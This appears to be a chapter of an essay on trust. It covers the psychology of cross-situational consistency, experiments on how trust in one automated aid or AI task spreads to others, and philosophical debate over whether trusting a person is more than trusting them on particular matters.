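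He handles only one renewal a year, so waiting for his record to grow will hardly help her tell whether he gets 99% of them right or 90%. She might learn more in an afternoon by giving him some old agreements to renew as an exercise, or by asking him how he would renew one.

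## How well does conduct in one decision predict conduct in another?

The colleague can learn about the assistant from practice renewals only if the assistant handles real ones in much the same way. Anyone who judges an agent as a whole makes a similar assumption, because she uses the agent's past decisions to predict different ones. Psychologists have been measuring the accuracy of such predictions for about a century, and some of their earliest studies were about honesty.

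### Honesty in schoolchildren

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children thought nobody would find out. In some tests, children marked their own papers after the researchers had secretly recorded the original answers. In others, they could cheat in games, athletic contests or take-home work. Hartshorne and May reported in *Studies in Deceit* (1928) that a child's conduct on one test only weakly predicted his conduct on a different one. They concluded that honesty was largely a set of habits tied to particular situations, rather than a single trait that some children had and others lacked.

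Psychologists measure this kind of consistency with a correlation, where 1 would mean that children's scores in one situation perfectly predicted their scores in another, and 0 would mean that they were no help. Mischel and Shoda (1995) write in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* that the search for high correlations was discouraging from the start. After decades of studies, most psychologists accept that the average correlation between situations is low but above zero.

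In his book *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel had used these results to challenge his whole field. He concluded that measures of broad traits poorly predicted what a person would do in a particular situation. In *From Personality and Assessment (1968) to Personality Science, 2009*, Mischel (2009) looks back at what the book did and did not claim, and at the theory of personality he developed in response to the problems it raised.

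Seymour Epstein's work seemed to support the opposite conclusion. In 1979 he showed that, for several kinds of response, measurements of a person become more reliable when averaged over more occasions. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* cites his result and a similar one by Jaccard from 1974. A person's single acts may look inconsistent because many things affect each one, even though a stable pattern appears in the averages.

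### Why averages are stable and single acts are not

Mischel and Epstein can both be right. Suppose that any two acts by the same person, in different situations, correlate at 0.2. Then lasting differences between people account for 20% of the variance in each act, and the other 80% comes from the particular occasion, such as how strong the temptation was or who was watching.

Averaging ten acts leaves the lasting part alone and divides the other part by ten, so the variance of the average is 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28. The correlation between one average of ten acts and another is the lasting part divided by the total:

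0.2/0.28 = 0.71.

For n acts that correlate at r, this becomes nr/(1 + (n − 1)r), which is the Spearman–Brown formula. Psychologists have used it since the early twentieth century. But the next single act has not had its occasional part averaged away. Its variance is still 1, so its correlation with the average of the ten earlier acts is only

0.2/√0.28 = 0.38.

| Acts in the record | Correlation with another average of the same length | Correlation with one new act |
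|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The last figure is the square root of 0.2, so even someone who knew exactly how honest each person was on average could account for only a fifth of the variation in what people did next.

A long record is therefore much more useful for predicting how someone will act on average than for predicting a single decision. An employer choosing between two candidates for a year's work cares about hundreds of future decisions, and the candidates' records will predict their average conduct well. The same records would be less help to a manager who cares only about how one of them will handle Tuesday's contract. Mischel and Shoda compare averages to climate. It is useful to know that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but that alone is a poor basis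 for forecasting tomorrow's weather.

Low correlations can still affect whom to trust. Suppose people act honestly 80% of the time in some range of tempting situations, and any two acts by the same person correlate at 0.2. After one honest act, the chance that the next will be honest rises to 84%, and after one dishonest act it falls to 64%. Under the kind of statistical model behind Jøsang and Ismail's formula, it rises to 91% after five honest acts in a row and 94% after ten. A trustor whose break-even probability is 90% should not rely on a stranger, or on someone she has seen act honestly once, but should rely on someone she has seen act honestly five times in a row.

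### If this situation, then that behaviour

Mischel and Shoda argue that some of the variation that averaging removes, which we have so far treated as noise, is a lasting part of the person. A child might be unusually aggressive in one situation and unusually gentle in another, summer after summer, and still come out average overall.

They tested this with colleagues at a residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Earlier researchers had mostly defined situations by place or activity, such as arithmetic tests or the school playground. Mischel and Shoda wanted situations that mattered to the children, so the researchers asked campers and staff to tell them everything about particular children. People often attached conditions to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". From these conditions the researchers chose five situations:

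- another child teased, provoked or threatened the child
- another child made a friendly approach
- an adult praised the child
- an adult warned the child
- an adult gave the child time out from the group's activity

Observers then watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. For each situation, the researchers worked out how far the child's behaviour was above or below the camp norm. They did this twice, using separate sets of occasions, and correlated the two patterns.

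Child 9 was much more verbally aggressive than other children when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than most when another child was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive when another child was friendly, and not particularly aggressive after a warning. Each child's two patterns correlated, at 0.89 for child 9 and 0.49 for child 28.

Comparing each child with the norm matters because nearly everyone is more cheerful at a party than at a funeral. If children differed only in how aggressive they were overall, any variation left after removing such effects should have been chance, and the patterns would have correlated at about zero. Instead, the average correlation was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. All four were statistically significant, although 0.19 is weak. Within the three unpleasant situations alone, the researchers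 also found stable patterns for verbal aggression (0.48) and compliance (0.45), but not for whining or prosocial talk.

These behaviours don't include honesty or competence at work, so a manager can't learn from the camp how stable her assistant's patterns are. But if adults have similar patterns in the things trustors care about, a trust profile has an advantage over a trust score, because averaging conduct into a single score hides them.

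To illustrate how large the advantage could be, suppose that acts correlate at 0.5 within the same kind of situation and at 0.2 across different kinds.

| Record | What the trustor wants to predict | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten acts, all of different kinds | one act of a new kind | 0.38 |
| Ten acts, all of one kind | one act of a different kind | 0.27 |
| One act | one act of the same kind | 0.50 |
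| Ten acts, all of one kind | one act of the same kind | 0.67 |

A single act of the same kind as the decision in question predicts better here than any number of acts of other kinds, which can never get above 0.45. This is a reason to try the assistant on a few old renewals, even though he has made a thousand other decisions. If the trustor doesn't know what kind of decision will come up, a varied record is a better guide than an equally long record of one kind.

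A profile helps only if its categories match the situations that change how the trustee behaves. The manager has sorted the assistant's decisions into scheduling, purchases and contracts. If he gives in whenever the other side is rude, she would do better to separate friendly negotiations from hostile ones, whether he is buying paper or agreeing a lease. Campers described each other in roughly this way without any training, so she may already know more about his patterns than she has recorded.

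### Do people have characters to trust?

Philosophers became interested in these experiments because, according to many ethical theories since Aristotle, people can have virtues such as honesty that they show in very different circumstances. In *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999), Gilbert Harman argued that we may have no good evidence for ordinary character traits, and that people often attribute behavior to character when the situation explains it.

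John Doris drew a narrower conclusion in *Lack of Character* (2002). He thought the evidence counted against robust traits, which hold across many kinds of situation, but he accepted local ones. A child might be reliably honest when marking his own tests but not when playing games. This fits decision-relative trust well. A teacher could rightly trust the child to mark his tests, but she would be wrong to infer that he was honest in general and let him keep score at football.

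Gopal Sreenivasan replied in *Errors about Errors* (2002) that the experiments had not tested robust traits properly. The researchers decided which acts counted as dishonest, and the children may not have agreed with them. A child who pockets loose change may believe that people can keep what they find, and one who lies to keep a friend out of trouble may think that loyalty comes first. If these children also refuse to cheat on tests, their conduct looks inconsistent to the researchers but not to the children themselves. A fair test would use clear cases, where the researchers and the children agree about what is honest.

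At Carleton College in Minnesota, Mischel and Peake repeatedly observed 63 students in places such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library, and let undergraduates choose which behaviours counted as conscientious. Students who thought of themselves as consistent were not significantly more consistent across situations than students who didn't. But Mischel and Shoda reanalysed the data and found that the students who saw themselves as consistent had stable patterns of behaviour from one situation to another, with an average correlation of nearly 0.5, while the others' patterns were hardly stable at all.

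This seems to me to weaken Sreenivasan's reply without refuting it. Undergraduates in general chose the behaviours, so an individual student might still have disagreed with the list, and the study measured conscientiousness rather than honesty. It does suggest that people who feel consistent are often correctly noticing that they react to the same situation in the same way each time.

Even if Sreenivasan is right, a trustor has to find out how the trustee sees things. An assistant may be scrupulous about the firm's money but see nothing wrong with telling a supplier that a rival has offered a lower price. He could have a robust trait of honesty, as he understands it, and still surprise a manager who understands honesty differently.

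### Do trustors keep their judgements separate?

Conduct in one decision predicts conduct in another to some extent, so a trustor should generalise somewhat. Psychologists have often tested whether people generalise by the right amount using machines whose reliability the experimenter can set.

Lee and Moray ran early experiments in 1992 and 1994 with a simulated pasteurisation plant that had three subsystems, which people could control by hand or leave to automation. One subsystem sometimes failed. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reports that trust in one subsystem could change without affecting trust in the others, which researchers call component-specific trust.

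Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, found the opposite. They asked 36 people to monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight, while also doing a tracking task. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. The participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate for the whole system, which Keller and Rice call system-wide trust. In the journal article they published on the same question in 2010, the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, according to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*

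People also judged the aids together when one bad aid made up less than half of the system, which might be more surprising than the result with two gauges. This happened in an experiment with three perfect aids and one imperfect one, and again with eight gauges, when one aid was only 70% reliable. In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms lowered trust in the other aids more than missed faults did.

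The effect can also make people worse at the task. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) had people supervise four drones that identified targets as enemy or friendly. When one drone was inaccurate, participants rated the other three as less trustworthy, even though those three were always right. Participants also spent longer checking images and made less accurate decisions, despite having information about each drone's performance. Lopez and colleagues describe another experiment in which giving the drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes did not prevent the effect.

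The name "system-wide trust" is a little misleading, because when one aid is faulty, people's trust in the reliable ones usually falls by less than their trust in the faulty one. This resembles partially pooling one agent's results across kinds of decision.

Using evidence about one part of a system to judge other parts may also be sensible to some extent. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people to imagine a flight, and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. This lowered their trust in the masks and in other devices on a list that included the autopilot and the landing gear. A second group of 120 people imagined driving a hired car, and a faulty fuel warning reduced trust in its other equipment too. Of about a dozen personal characteristics, only negative feelings about automation failures predicted how far people's distrust spread.

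These people may have reasoned quite well, since they knew nothing else about the car and a broken warning light is some evidence that the hire company neglects its cars. But in the experiments with gauges and drones, the researchers set each aid's reliability separately, so one aid's errors were not evidence about the others. Those experiments show that people generalise when they shouldn't, but not that they generalise too much in everyday life, where failures often have a common cause.

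### What makes people separate them?

Lopez and colleagues had 82 students use a simulated smart home to adjust the lights in four rooms, either by hand or with a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different assistant, with its own voice, for each room. The automation worked perfectly for 12 rounds. For the next 48, the living room's lights were only 60% reliable. Afterwards, the students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100.

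| | Trust after 12 perfect rounds | Trust after the living room's errors |
|---|---|---|
| One voice: living room | 47 | 21 |
| One voice: other rooms (average) | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices: living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices: other rooms (average) | 45 | 42 |

Trust in the other rooms fell slightly with four voices, though not significantly, and rose sharply with one. Lopez and colleagues count the rise as system-wide trust, since problems in one room changed people's opinion of the others, but it is the reverse of what happened in the drone experiments. The reliable rooms may have looked better next to one that kept failing. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the students might also have been correcting ratings that were initially too low. The number of voices made no significant difference to how often the students used the automation, so it may have affected their reported trust more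 than their behavior.

Experience might matter more than design. Most of these experiments tested beginners for an hour or less, while Lee and Moray's lasted several days. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons and colleagues in which 13 experienced fighter pilots flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator, monitoring four drones in each. In four of the scenarios, one drone was unreliable, but the pilots' trust in the others did not fall significantly. With only 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and Lyons says it needs repeating. *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which an unreliable drone again reduced people's trust in a perfectly reliable one, and their use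 of it.

All of these studies concern separate devices or components, but a person who does several kinds of work is more like a single AI system that does several tasks. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used a simulated AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The system's accuracy differed between tasks. People whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within each task, participants revised their estimates about half as fast as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require, so an expectation wrongly carried over from an earlier task could last a long time.

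Biswas and colleagues suggest that rational users would reset their beliefs for each new task. This seems too strict. If systems that are good at grammar tend to be good at planning travel, users should carry over some of their beliefs from one task to the other, and how much depends on how strongly the two abilities are correlated. People's slow revision of their expectations is a clearer mistake, because they kept relying on those expectations when they had better evidence.

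The timing of errors can also affect how far a trustor generalises. In Chen's password game between language models, the two Claude models aimed about a quarter of their checks at a partner that had made one early error. After two errors in a row, Claude Opus 4.6 aimed 53% of its checks at the partner, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57%. When the same two errors came far apart, the shares were 37% and 24%, even though the second error was more recent. Chen's explanation is that the models carry forward a compressed story about the partner, and that two errors together make a better story than two separate ones. A run of errors can be evidence that something has changed, such as an assistant falling ill or no longer caring. But a trustor who relies on the story could overlook someone who fails just as often at longer intervals.

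The cost of generalising too much depends on the break-even probabilities. Suppose the assistant's failed contracts led the manager to lower all her estimates by 20 percentage points. She would put his scheduling at 79% and still leave it to him, since it requires only 33%. But she would put his purchases at 75%, below the 80% they require, and take them back. At 90 purchases a year, this would cost her $3,375 a year, even though he was as good at them as before.

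## Is trusting a person more than trusting them on many particular matters?

A manager who thinks less of all of an assistant's work after a few failed contracts might say that she no longer trusts him. She could be summarizing a list of things she no longer trusts him to do, or describing an attitude towards him from which that list follows. Philosophers disagree about which is right. If trust in a person is more than the list, even a complete trust profile would not fully describe it.

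### What "I trust her" might be short for

Suppose a client says she trusts her lawyer. If this summarises many cases of three-place trust, we should be able to say which ones.

A client who says she trusts her lawyer can't mean that she trusts the lawyer to do everything. *The Attitude of Trust is Basic* (Faulkner 2015) points out that there is always a limit to what we will trust others to do. The client doesn't trust her lawyer to take out her appendix. She also can't mean only that there is something she trusts the lawyer to do, because she could trust the lawyer to turn up in court on time and still think her dishonest.

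Trusting someone on most things is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting them as a person. A client may trust her lawyer but have no confidence in the lawyer's cooking, driving or anything else outside legal work, and most of what people do is outside legal work. A woman might trust her husband with the children, the car and the accounts but suspect that he is having an affair, and she would mislead a friend if she said that she trusted him. It is also unclear how to count the things someone is trusted with, since handling a divorce could be one thing or five hundred.

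The client's overall trust in her lawyer may not be an average of her trust on particular matters. The manager's assistant got 98.35% of his 1,000 decisions right. If he then steals $20 and the manager records it as one more failure, his average only falls to 98.25%, but many managers would stop trusting him altogether. The amount is too trivial to justify giving the theft more weight, so she would have to weight it by how much it damaged her trust in him, which the average was supposed to measure.

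Noonan (2021), in *No Trust is Hybrid*, offers a better version, in which context determines the range of actions. When he says that he trusts his son, he means that he trusts his son to do a significant range of things for the family's well-being, such as giving Noonan a lift. Similarly, the client would mean that she trusts her lawyer to advise her honestly, meet deadlines and keep her secrets. This explains why she can say "I trust her" to a friend who needs a lawyer and "I don't" to a friend who is thinking of lending the lawyer a car.

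Faulkner had already rejected a restricted range, because there is no particular way in which one person must rely on another to trust them. Letting the range vary with the context partly answers him. But the range also has to include actions that nobody has thought of. If the other side sends the lawyer a confidential file by mistake, the client expects her to deal with it properly, although neither has considered the possibility. The range then becomes something like "whatever she ought to do as my lawyer", which describes a role rather than listing actions the client has considered.

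Katherine Hawley's account is open-ended in a similar way. She thinks that trusting someone in general, rather than with a particular task, is relying on them to fulfil whatever commitments they may have. This covers unforeseen cases but seems too demanding. Someone who is always late for lunch with her friends breaks a commitment each time. Her friends no longer rely on her to be punctual, but most of them would still say that they trust her.

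### Why start with tasks?

Despite these difficulties, most philosophers of trust start from the three-place form because it suits many of the questions they want to answer. In *On Defining "Reliance" and "Trust"*, de Fine Licht and Brülde (2021) choose it because it best fits the purposes of a definition, such as explaining why people cooperate and working out what kind of trust to promote. They add that a good definition should still allow for trust in institutions and in people generally.

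In Richard Holton's 1994 account, trusting someone to do something means relying on them to do it while taking the "participant stance" towards them. We take this stance towards people we hold responsible for what they do, and it leaves us open to feeling betrayed. In his example, a drama student stands in a circle of classmates, shuts her eyes and falls backwards for them to catch her. Holton thinks she can decide to trust them without believing that they will catch her.

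Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, calls this entrusting and thinks full trust also requires the belief. Suppose two people agree to meet for dinner, and one learns that the other's friends are celebrating elsewhere that evening. He doubts she will come but goes to the restaurant anyway. When she arrives and finds out, she may care less about his decision to go than about his doubt, which shows that he did not fully trust her.

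Hieronymi chooses to discuss only trusting someone to do something, without arguing that this is more basic than trusting a person. Hawley does treat trusting someone to do something as basic, and Hardin also starts from particular tasks.

### Why start with the person?

Faulkner thinks that trusting a particular person and simply being a trusting person are more basic forms of trust than trusting someone to do a particular thing. Suppose a car owner accepts a mechanic's quote without asking for a second one. In Faulkner's view, the fundamental explanation is that she trusts the mechanic. He considers trusting the mechanic to give a fair quote a hybrid of an action, relying on the quote, and the attitude behind it.

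One of Faulkner's arguments is that trusting someone implies trusting them to do something or other, but trusting them to do one thing doesn't imply trusting them more generally. Another is about trustworthiness. Suppose a man asks a friend for her car to carry out a plan that can only end badly, and she refuses. If being trustworthy meant doing what others trust us to do, her refusal would make her untrustworthy, but she was right to refuse. Faulkner concludes that trustworthiness corresponds to a simpler kind of trust. If the man just trusted his friend, he would expect her to do what was right, whatever that turned out to be.

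Faulkner also takes up Baier's requirement that an account of trust should cover infants. A baby can have confidence in its mother without being able to think about what she has committed herself to, or whether she will treat its dependence on her as a reason to act.

Noonan replies that trusting someone to do something is as much an attitude as trusting a person. Someone could trust a shopkeeper to deliver his customers' orders without ever buying from him. In another example, a friend called Tom offers to bring the drinks to a party. The host doesn't need him to and accepts only because Tom likes to feel needed. The host trusts Tom to bring the drinks without depending on it, and will be disappointed in him if he doesn't. For Noonan, this trust is the belief that Tom has a commitment and will meet it because he recognises it.

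These examples seem to refute the claim that three-place trust must include an action. Noonan can also explain the case of the borrowed car. In his version, the man is a teenager who demands the keys from his father. The father's commitments to his son include not helping him put himself in danger, so the father is trustworthy if he keeps that commitment, whatever his son expects.

His reply about infants is less convincing. He says a baby trusts its mother as a dog trusts its master to feed it, which is just a belief about what someone will do. People have the same kind of trust in a bookcase, and he gives up on finding anything richer in the baby's attitude.

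Noonan's main claim is that, in a given context, a full list of the actions one person trusts another to do would settle whether she trusts him. Faulkner could accept this and still be right that trusting him explains why she trusts him to do those things. Similarly, a full list of symptoms might settle whether a patient has measles, even though the measles causes the symptoms. To show that the list of actions leaves something out, Faulkner would need an example of two people who trust the lawyer to do exactly the same things, only one of whom trusts the lawyer.

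It is hard to find such a pair. Two clients might leave the same work to her with the same confidence, while one keeps wondering about her and the other, in Nguyen's sense, has stopped questioning her. But someone on Noonan's side could say that the anxious client doesn't fully trust her with any of the work. *The Metaphysics of Trust* offers another account that conflicts with Faulkner's, explaining the attitude of trust as a disposition to behave trustingly in certain circumstances.

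Karen Jones made an earlier objection to three-place accounts in "Trust and Terror" (2004). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, she argues that they can't explain what she calls basal trust, a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines. For example, someone might no longer feel safe on trains after a bombing, even though she may never have thought about the other passengers before, let alone trusted each of them not to attack her. Faulkner makes a related point with a remark by the philosopher Bernard Williams. We normally take it for granted that strangers won't attack us, and a stranger who said "I promise not to murder you" would not reassure us.

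A three-place theorist could say that the passenger used to trust every stranger on every train and that the bomb changed all these attitudes at once. It seems simpler to say that she lost one attitude, a trust in people in general. But even if that attitude is basic, trust in a particular lawyer or assistant might still be built up from trusting them on particular matters.

### Distrust

Holton had changed his position by 2017. In "Trust as a Two-Place Relation", he and Jacopo Domenicucci argue that trust is fundamentally like love and friendship, which hold between two people and don't involve a particular task. As part of their case, they say that "we simply distrust, or mistrust, a person" (quoted in D'Cruz's *Trust and Distrust*), and do not distrust someone to do something. Faulkner makes the same observation. If distrust doesn't involve a task, and trust is the corresponding attitude,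 then perhaps trust doesn't need one either.

The observation about English is correct, and Noonan reports that a Google search turned up no exceptions. But he thinks people can have the attitude even though they don't use the phrase. Suppose a householder believes that her postman is committed to delivering her letters but doubts that he will, because he is afraid of her dog. Noonan counts this as distrust on a particular matter. She doesn't trust her car mechanic to deliver the letters either, but she doesn't distrust him, since it isn't his job. English speakers also talk of distrusting someone with money or distrusting his judgement of wine, so distrust can be limited to a particular subject.

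Hawley defines distrust in nearly the same way, as believing that someone has a commitment and not relying on them to meet it. D'Cruz tests this definition with a financier who has bought insurance that pays him if certain borrowers default. He believes they have a commitment to repay their loans, but he doesn't rely on them to do it and hopes they won't. It seems odd to say he distrusts them, and D'Cruz suggests that distrust may have to be a defence against a threat.

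He also describes someone with a difficult court case whose nephew, a newly qualified lawyer, begs to take it on. Turning the nephew down for lack of experience need not involve distrust, even if he is completely committed, but it might if he ought to have known that he wasn't ready.

Distrust may not have to concern a particular task. The philosopher Meena Krishnamurthy interprets Martin Luther King's distrust of white moderates as a confident belief that they would not, on their own, act as justice required. D'Cruz thinks distrust is often vaguer than this. A patient may suspect that her doctor is inattentive, or too easily swayed by drug companies, without expecting him to fail in any specific duty.

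Faulkner also concludes that when we stop trusting a person, what remains is distrust. A girl leaves her diary on her desk because she trusts her parents and so presumes that they won't read it. If she stops trusting them, she can no longer presume this. But with a particular task, trust can be absent simply because nobody is relying on anyone, as with the mechanic and the post.

D'Cruz replies that there is a neutral state even when no task is in question. He neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues about financial planning, because he has no evidence either way. A trustor can also return to this state. If she learns that someone with an excellent record had no choice but to behave well, she loses her reason to trust him but gains no reason to think badly of him.

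D'Cruz prefers a middle position, that people trust and perhaps distrust each other within a domain, such as money or medicine. *Trust within Limits* defends this as the basic notion of trust. This view fits much of ordinary speech, but a domain is also a group of decisions. "I trust him with purchases" covers both paper clips and lathes, so we can ask again whether it is a summary of trust in him on particular purchases or something more.

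Distrust also spreads across domains more easily than trust does. D'Cruz says that if a householder distrusts someone with her wiring, it is probably because he offered to do it and she suspects that he doesn't know his own limits. She then has a reason to doubt what he says about his plumbing skills too. If she thinks he offered because he doesn't care what happens to her, she has a reason to distrust him much more widely. She might be right to generalise, unlike the people who let one faulty drone lower their trust in the others.

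### Roles and reasons

The client's trust in her lawyer seemed to depend on the lawyer's role. Kelsall (2022) argues in *'Trusting-to' and 'Trusting-as'* that whenever we trust someone to do something, we also trust them as something, such as a friend or a colleague. In his example, John tells Charlie a secret because he believes Charlie is a close friend. Charlie secretly dislikes John and keeps the secret only because John is rich and well connected.

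Charlie does what John trusts him to do, but John would be deeply hurt if he discovered Charlie's motive. If Charlie were John's accountant, his motive might not matter to John. On Kelsall's view, the relationship determines whether trustworthiness requires a particular motive. The relationship can also explain how context determines the right actions on Noonan's view, including ones nobody has foreseen.

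Hinchman's *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed* changes the three-place form instead. He thinks the basic form is "A does something through trust in B", where the trustor is the one who acts. Suppose the assistant says a contract will be ready on Friday, and the manager promises it to a customer. She makes her promise through trust in him, because his assurance gave her a reason to make it. The action can be slight. Someone who leaves the picnic plans to a friend may do nothing except rest assured the friend will see to them.

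Hinchman uses this to separate betraying someone's trust from disappointing it, which for him means only failing to do the thing. If the assistant finishes the contract on time but only because somebody forced him to, he has betrayed the manager's trust without disappointing it. Suppose instead that on Friday morning he finds an error in the contract that would ruin the firm, can't reach the manager, and holds the contract back. He has not done what he said he would do, but he has been faithful to the purpose behind it.

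Hinchman agrees with Faulkner that trusting a person to do a task rests on something more basic, but he denies that this is two-place trust. He also thinks that two-place accounts make trust too moral. An assistant could betray the manager's trust by misunderstanding what his promise required, without bearing any ill will or deserving resentment. Hinchman's account fits promises and advice well, but it seems to fit the trust of babies and train passengers less well, since nobody has given them an assurance.

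### What changes when trust moves to the person

Whichever form of trust is basic, combining many judgements into one is enough to change some of what trust means. If the manager trusts her assistant with a particular purchase, she expects it to go well, but if "I trust him" sums up a year of his decisions, she expects 16 or 17 failures in the next thousand. One failed purchase is then no reason to think she was wrong about him, although 60 failures would be.

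The two judgements also differ in what they imply she should do. If trusting him with a purchase means thinking he is reliable enough to justify delegating it, then she should delegate any purchase she trusts him with. If she trusts him as a whole, she still needs to know what is at stake before deciding whether to delegate a particular matter. She can consistently trust him as a whole but not with a particular contract.

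A summary of particular judgements can explain why one small theft does so much damage. A manager who combines judgements carefully would ask what caused the $20 theft and where else the same cause might operate, rather than treat it as just one failure in a thousand. Suppose she now expects him to steal from one purchase in five. Her estimate of his success with purchases falls from 0.95 to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. This is below the 0.80 that purchases require, so she takes them back. Scheduling gives him nothing to steal, so she leaves it to him. A sudden loss of trust is therefore compatible with either view.

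The views differ on how to describe her afterwards. If trust in him is a summary, she has stopped trusting him with purchases and still trusts him with scheduling. If trust in him is basic, she has stopped trusting him and merely relies on him for scheduling, as Baier's customers rely on the shop where someone poisoned the food. Her estimates and decisions could be the same on both descriptions. But if he began to neglect the scheduling, she might feel let down by him on the first description and only annoyed on the second.

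The summary view and Faulkner's view also differ about whether trust in a person can come before trust on particular matters. On the summary view, the manager can't trust someone as a whole until she has formed some particular judgements about him, even if they are only guesses, because her trust summarises those judgements. If Faulkner is right, she could trust him before she had any view about what he would do, and this trust could then lead her to leave particular things to him. If she had a complete list of what she trusted him to do, "I trust him" would add nothing to it on the summary view, but on Faulkner's view it would explain why she trusted him to do those things.

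It is harder to say which view betrayal supports. If trust in the assistant were only a summary of his success rates, he could betray the manager only by failing at something. But Charlie betrays John without failing at anything. This shows that trust is more than a summary of success rates, but it doesn't show that two-place trust is basic, because Kelsall and Hinchman can both explain such cases without it. Even Noonan's three-place trust includes the belief that the trustee will act because he recognises his commitment.

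A manager could combine many judgements of that kind and still keep the reasons. The scores from 70% to 98.4% left out the assistant's reasons because they combined only his successes and failures, so the reasons were missing even before she averaged the scores. A trust profile that gives a success rate for every kind of decision would also leave them out, but a rough remark such as "he's careful with money because he knows we depend on him" would keep some of them.

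### How a trustee can supply the missing detail

Someone who hears only "I trust him" doesn't know which decisions to keep for herself, but the assistant may know and can tell her. Jones develops this idea in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*. She starts with what she calls basic trustworthiness, a relation between two parties and a domain. B is trustworthy with respect to A in a domain if B is competent in it and would treat A's counting on her there as a compelling reason to act. Only something serious should outweigh that reason.

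People have what Jones calls a "patchwork of competences", so nobody can be trustworthy in this sense about everything. People who need help also have to know whom to ask. Jones therefore describes rich trustworthiness, which adds the ability to signal where others can and cannot count on us. This requires people to know their own limits and to understand what others will take as a signal. A uniform or a job title may create expectations before the person says anything, and the person may need to correct them.

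Jones thinks people signal their trustworthiness better through actions than through words, by doing something that anticipates how others would want to count on them. Friends can help them see their strengths and weaknesses, and certification boards can vouch for some of their skills. Signals can fail through no fault of the sender, since prejudice may stop others from trusting someone who deserves it.

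If the assistant had told the colleague who borrowed him not to count on him for large contracts, she would have handled those herself and done as well as if she had known his full profile.

He could do even better than the profile if he could tell which contracts were beyond him. Of ten contracts, he would get about seven right. If he took those seven and handed back the other three, she would gain a further $14,000. Suppose instead that he recognises only a share d of the contracts he would fail at, and never hands back one that he would get right. Leaving the contracts to him on these terms gains her, for each contract that comes up,

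0.7 × $2,000 − 0.3 × (1 − d) × $50,000.

This is positive only if d is above about 0.91. He has to spot at least ten out of every eleven contracts he would get wrong, which is a lot to ask of someone who gets 30% of contracts wrong. Handing back a contract he would have got right costs her only $2,000, so he should hand back any he is unsure about.

He also needs to be willing to say when he is out of his depth. An assistant who wants a promotion has a reason to overstate what he can do, just as the adviser on commission had a reason to exaggerate his recommendations. The colleague can therefore use his signals only if she trusts him to be honest about his limits. This honesty is one more particular matter on which she has to trust him, but it comes up with every other decision, including those nobody foresaw. If "I trust him" means at least that he will speak up when he is out of his depth,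 it is much more useful to her than his average.

Jones considers whether someone who signals her limits properly is trustworthy in general, even where others can't count on her. But different people can count on the same person for incompatible things. A spy in a genocidal army has to let down her commanders to be trustworthy to the people who sent her, and she can't honestly signal this to both. For the same reason, Jones doubts that trustworthiness is a virtue like honesty. Before the colleague borrows the assistant, she should also ask whether he would be as trustworthy to her as he is to the manager, especially if she and the manager ever want different things from him.
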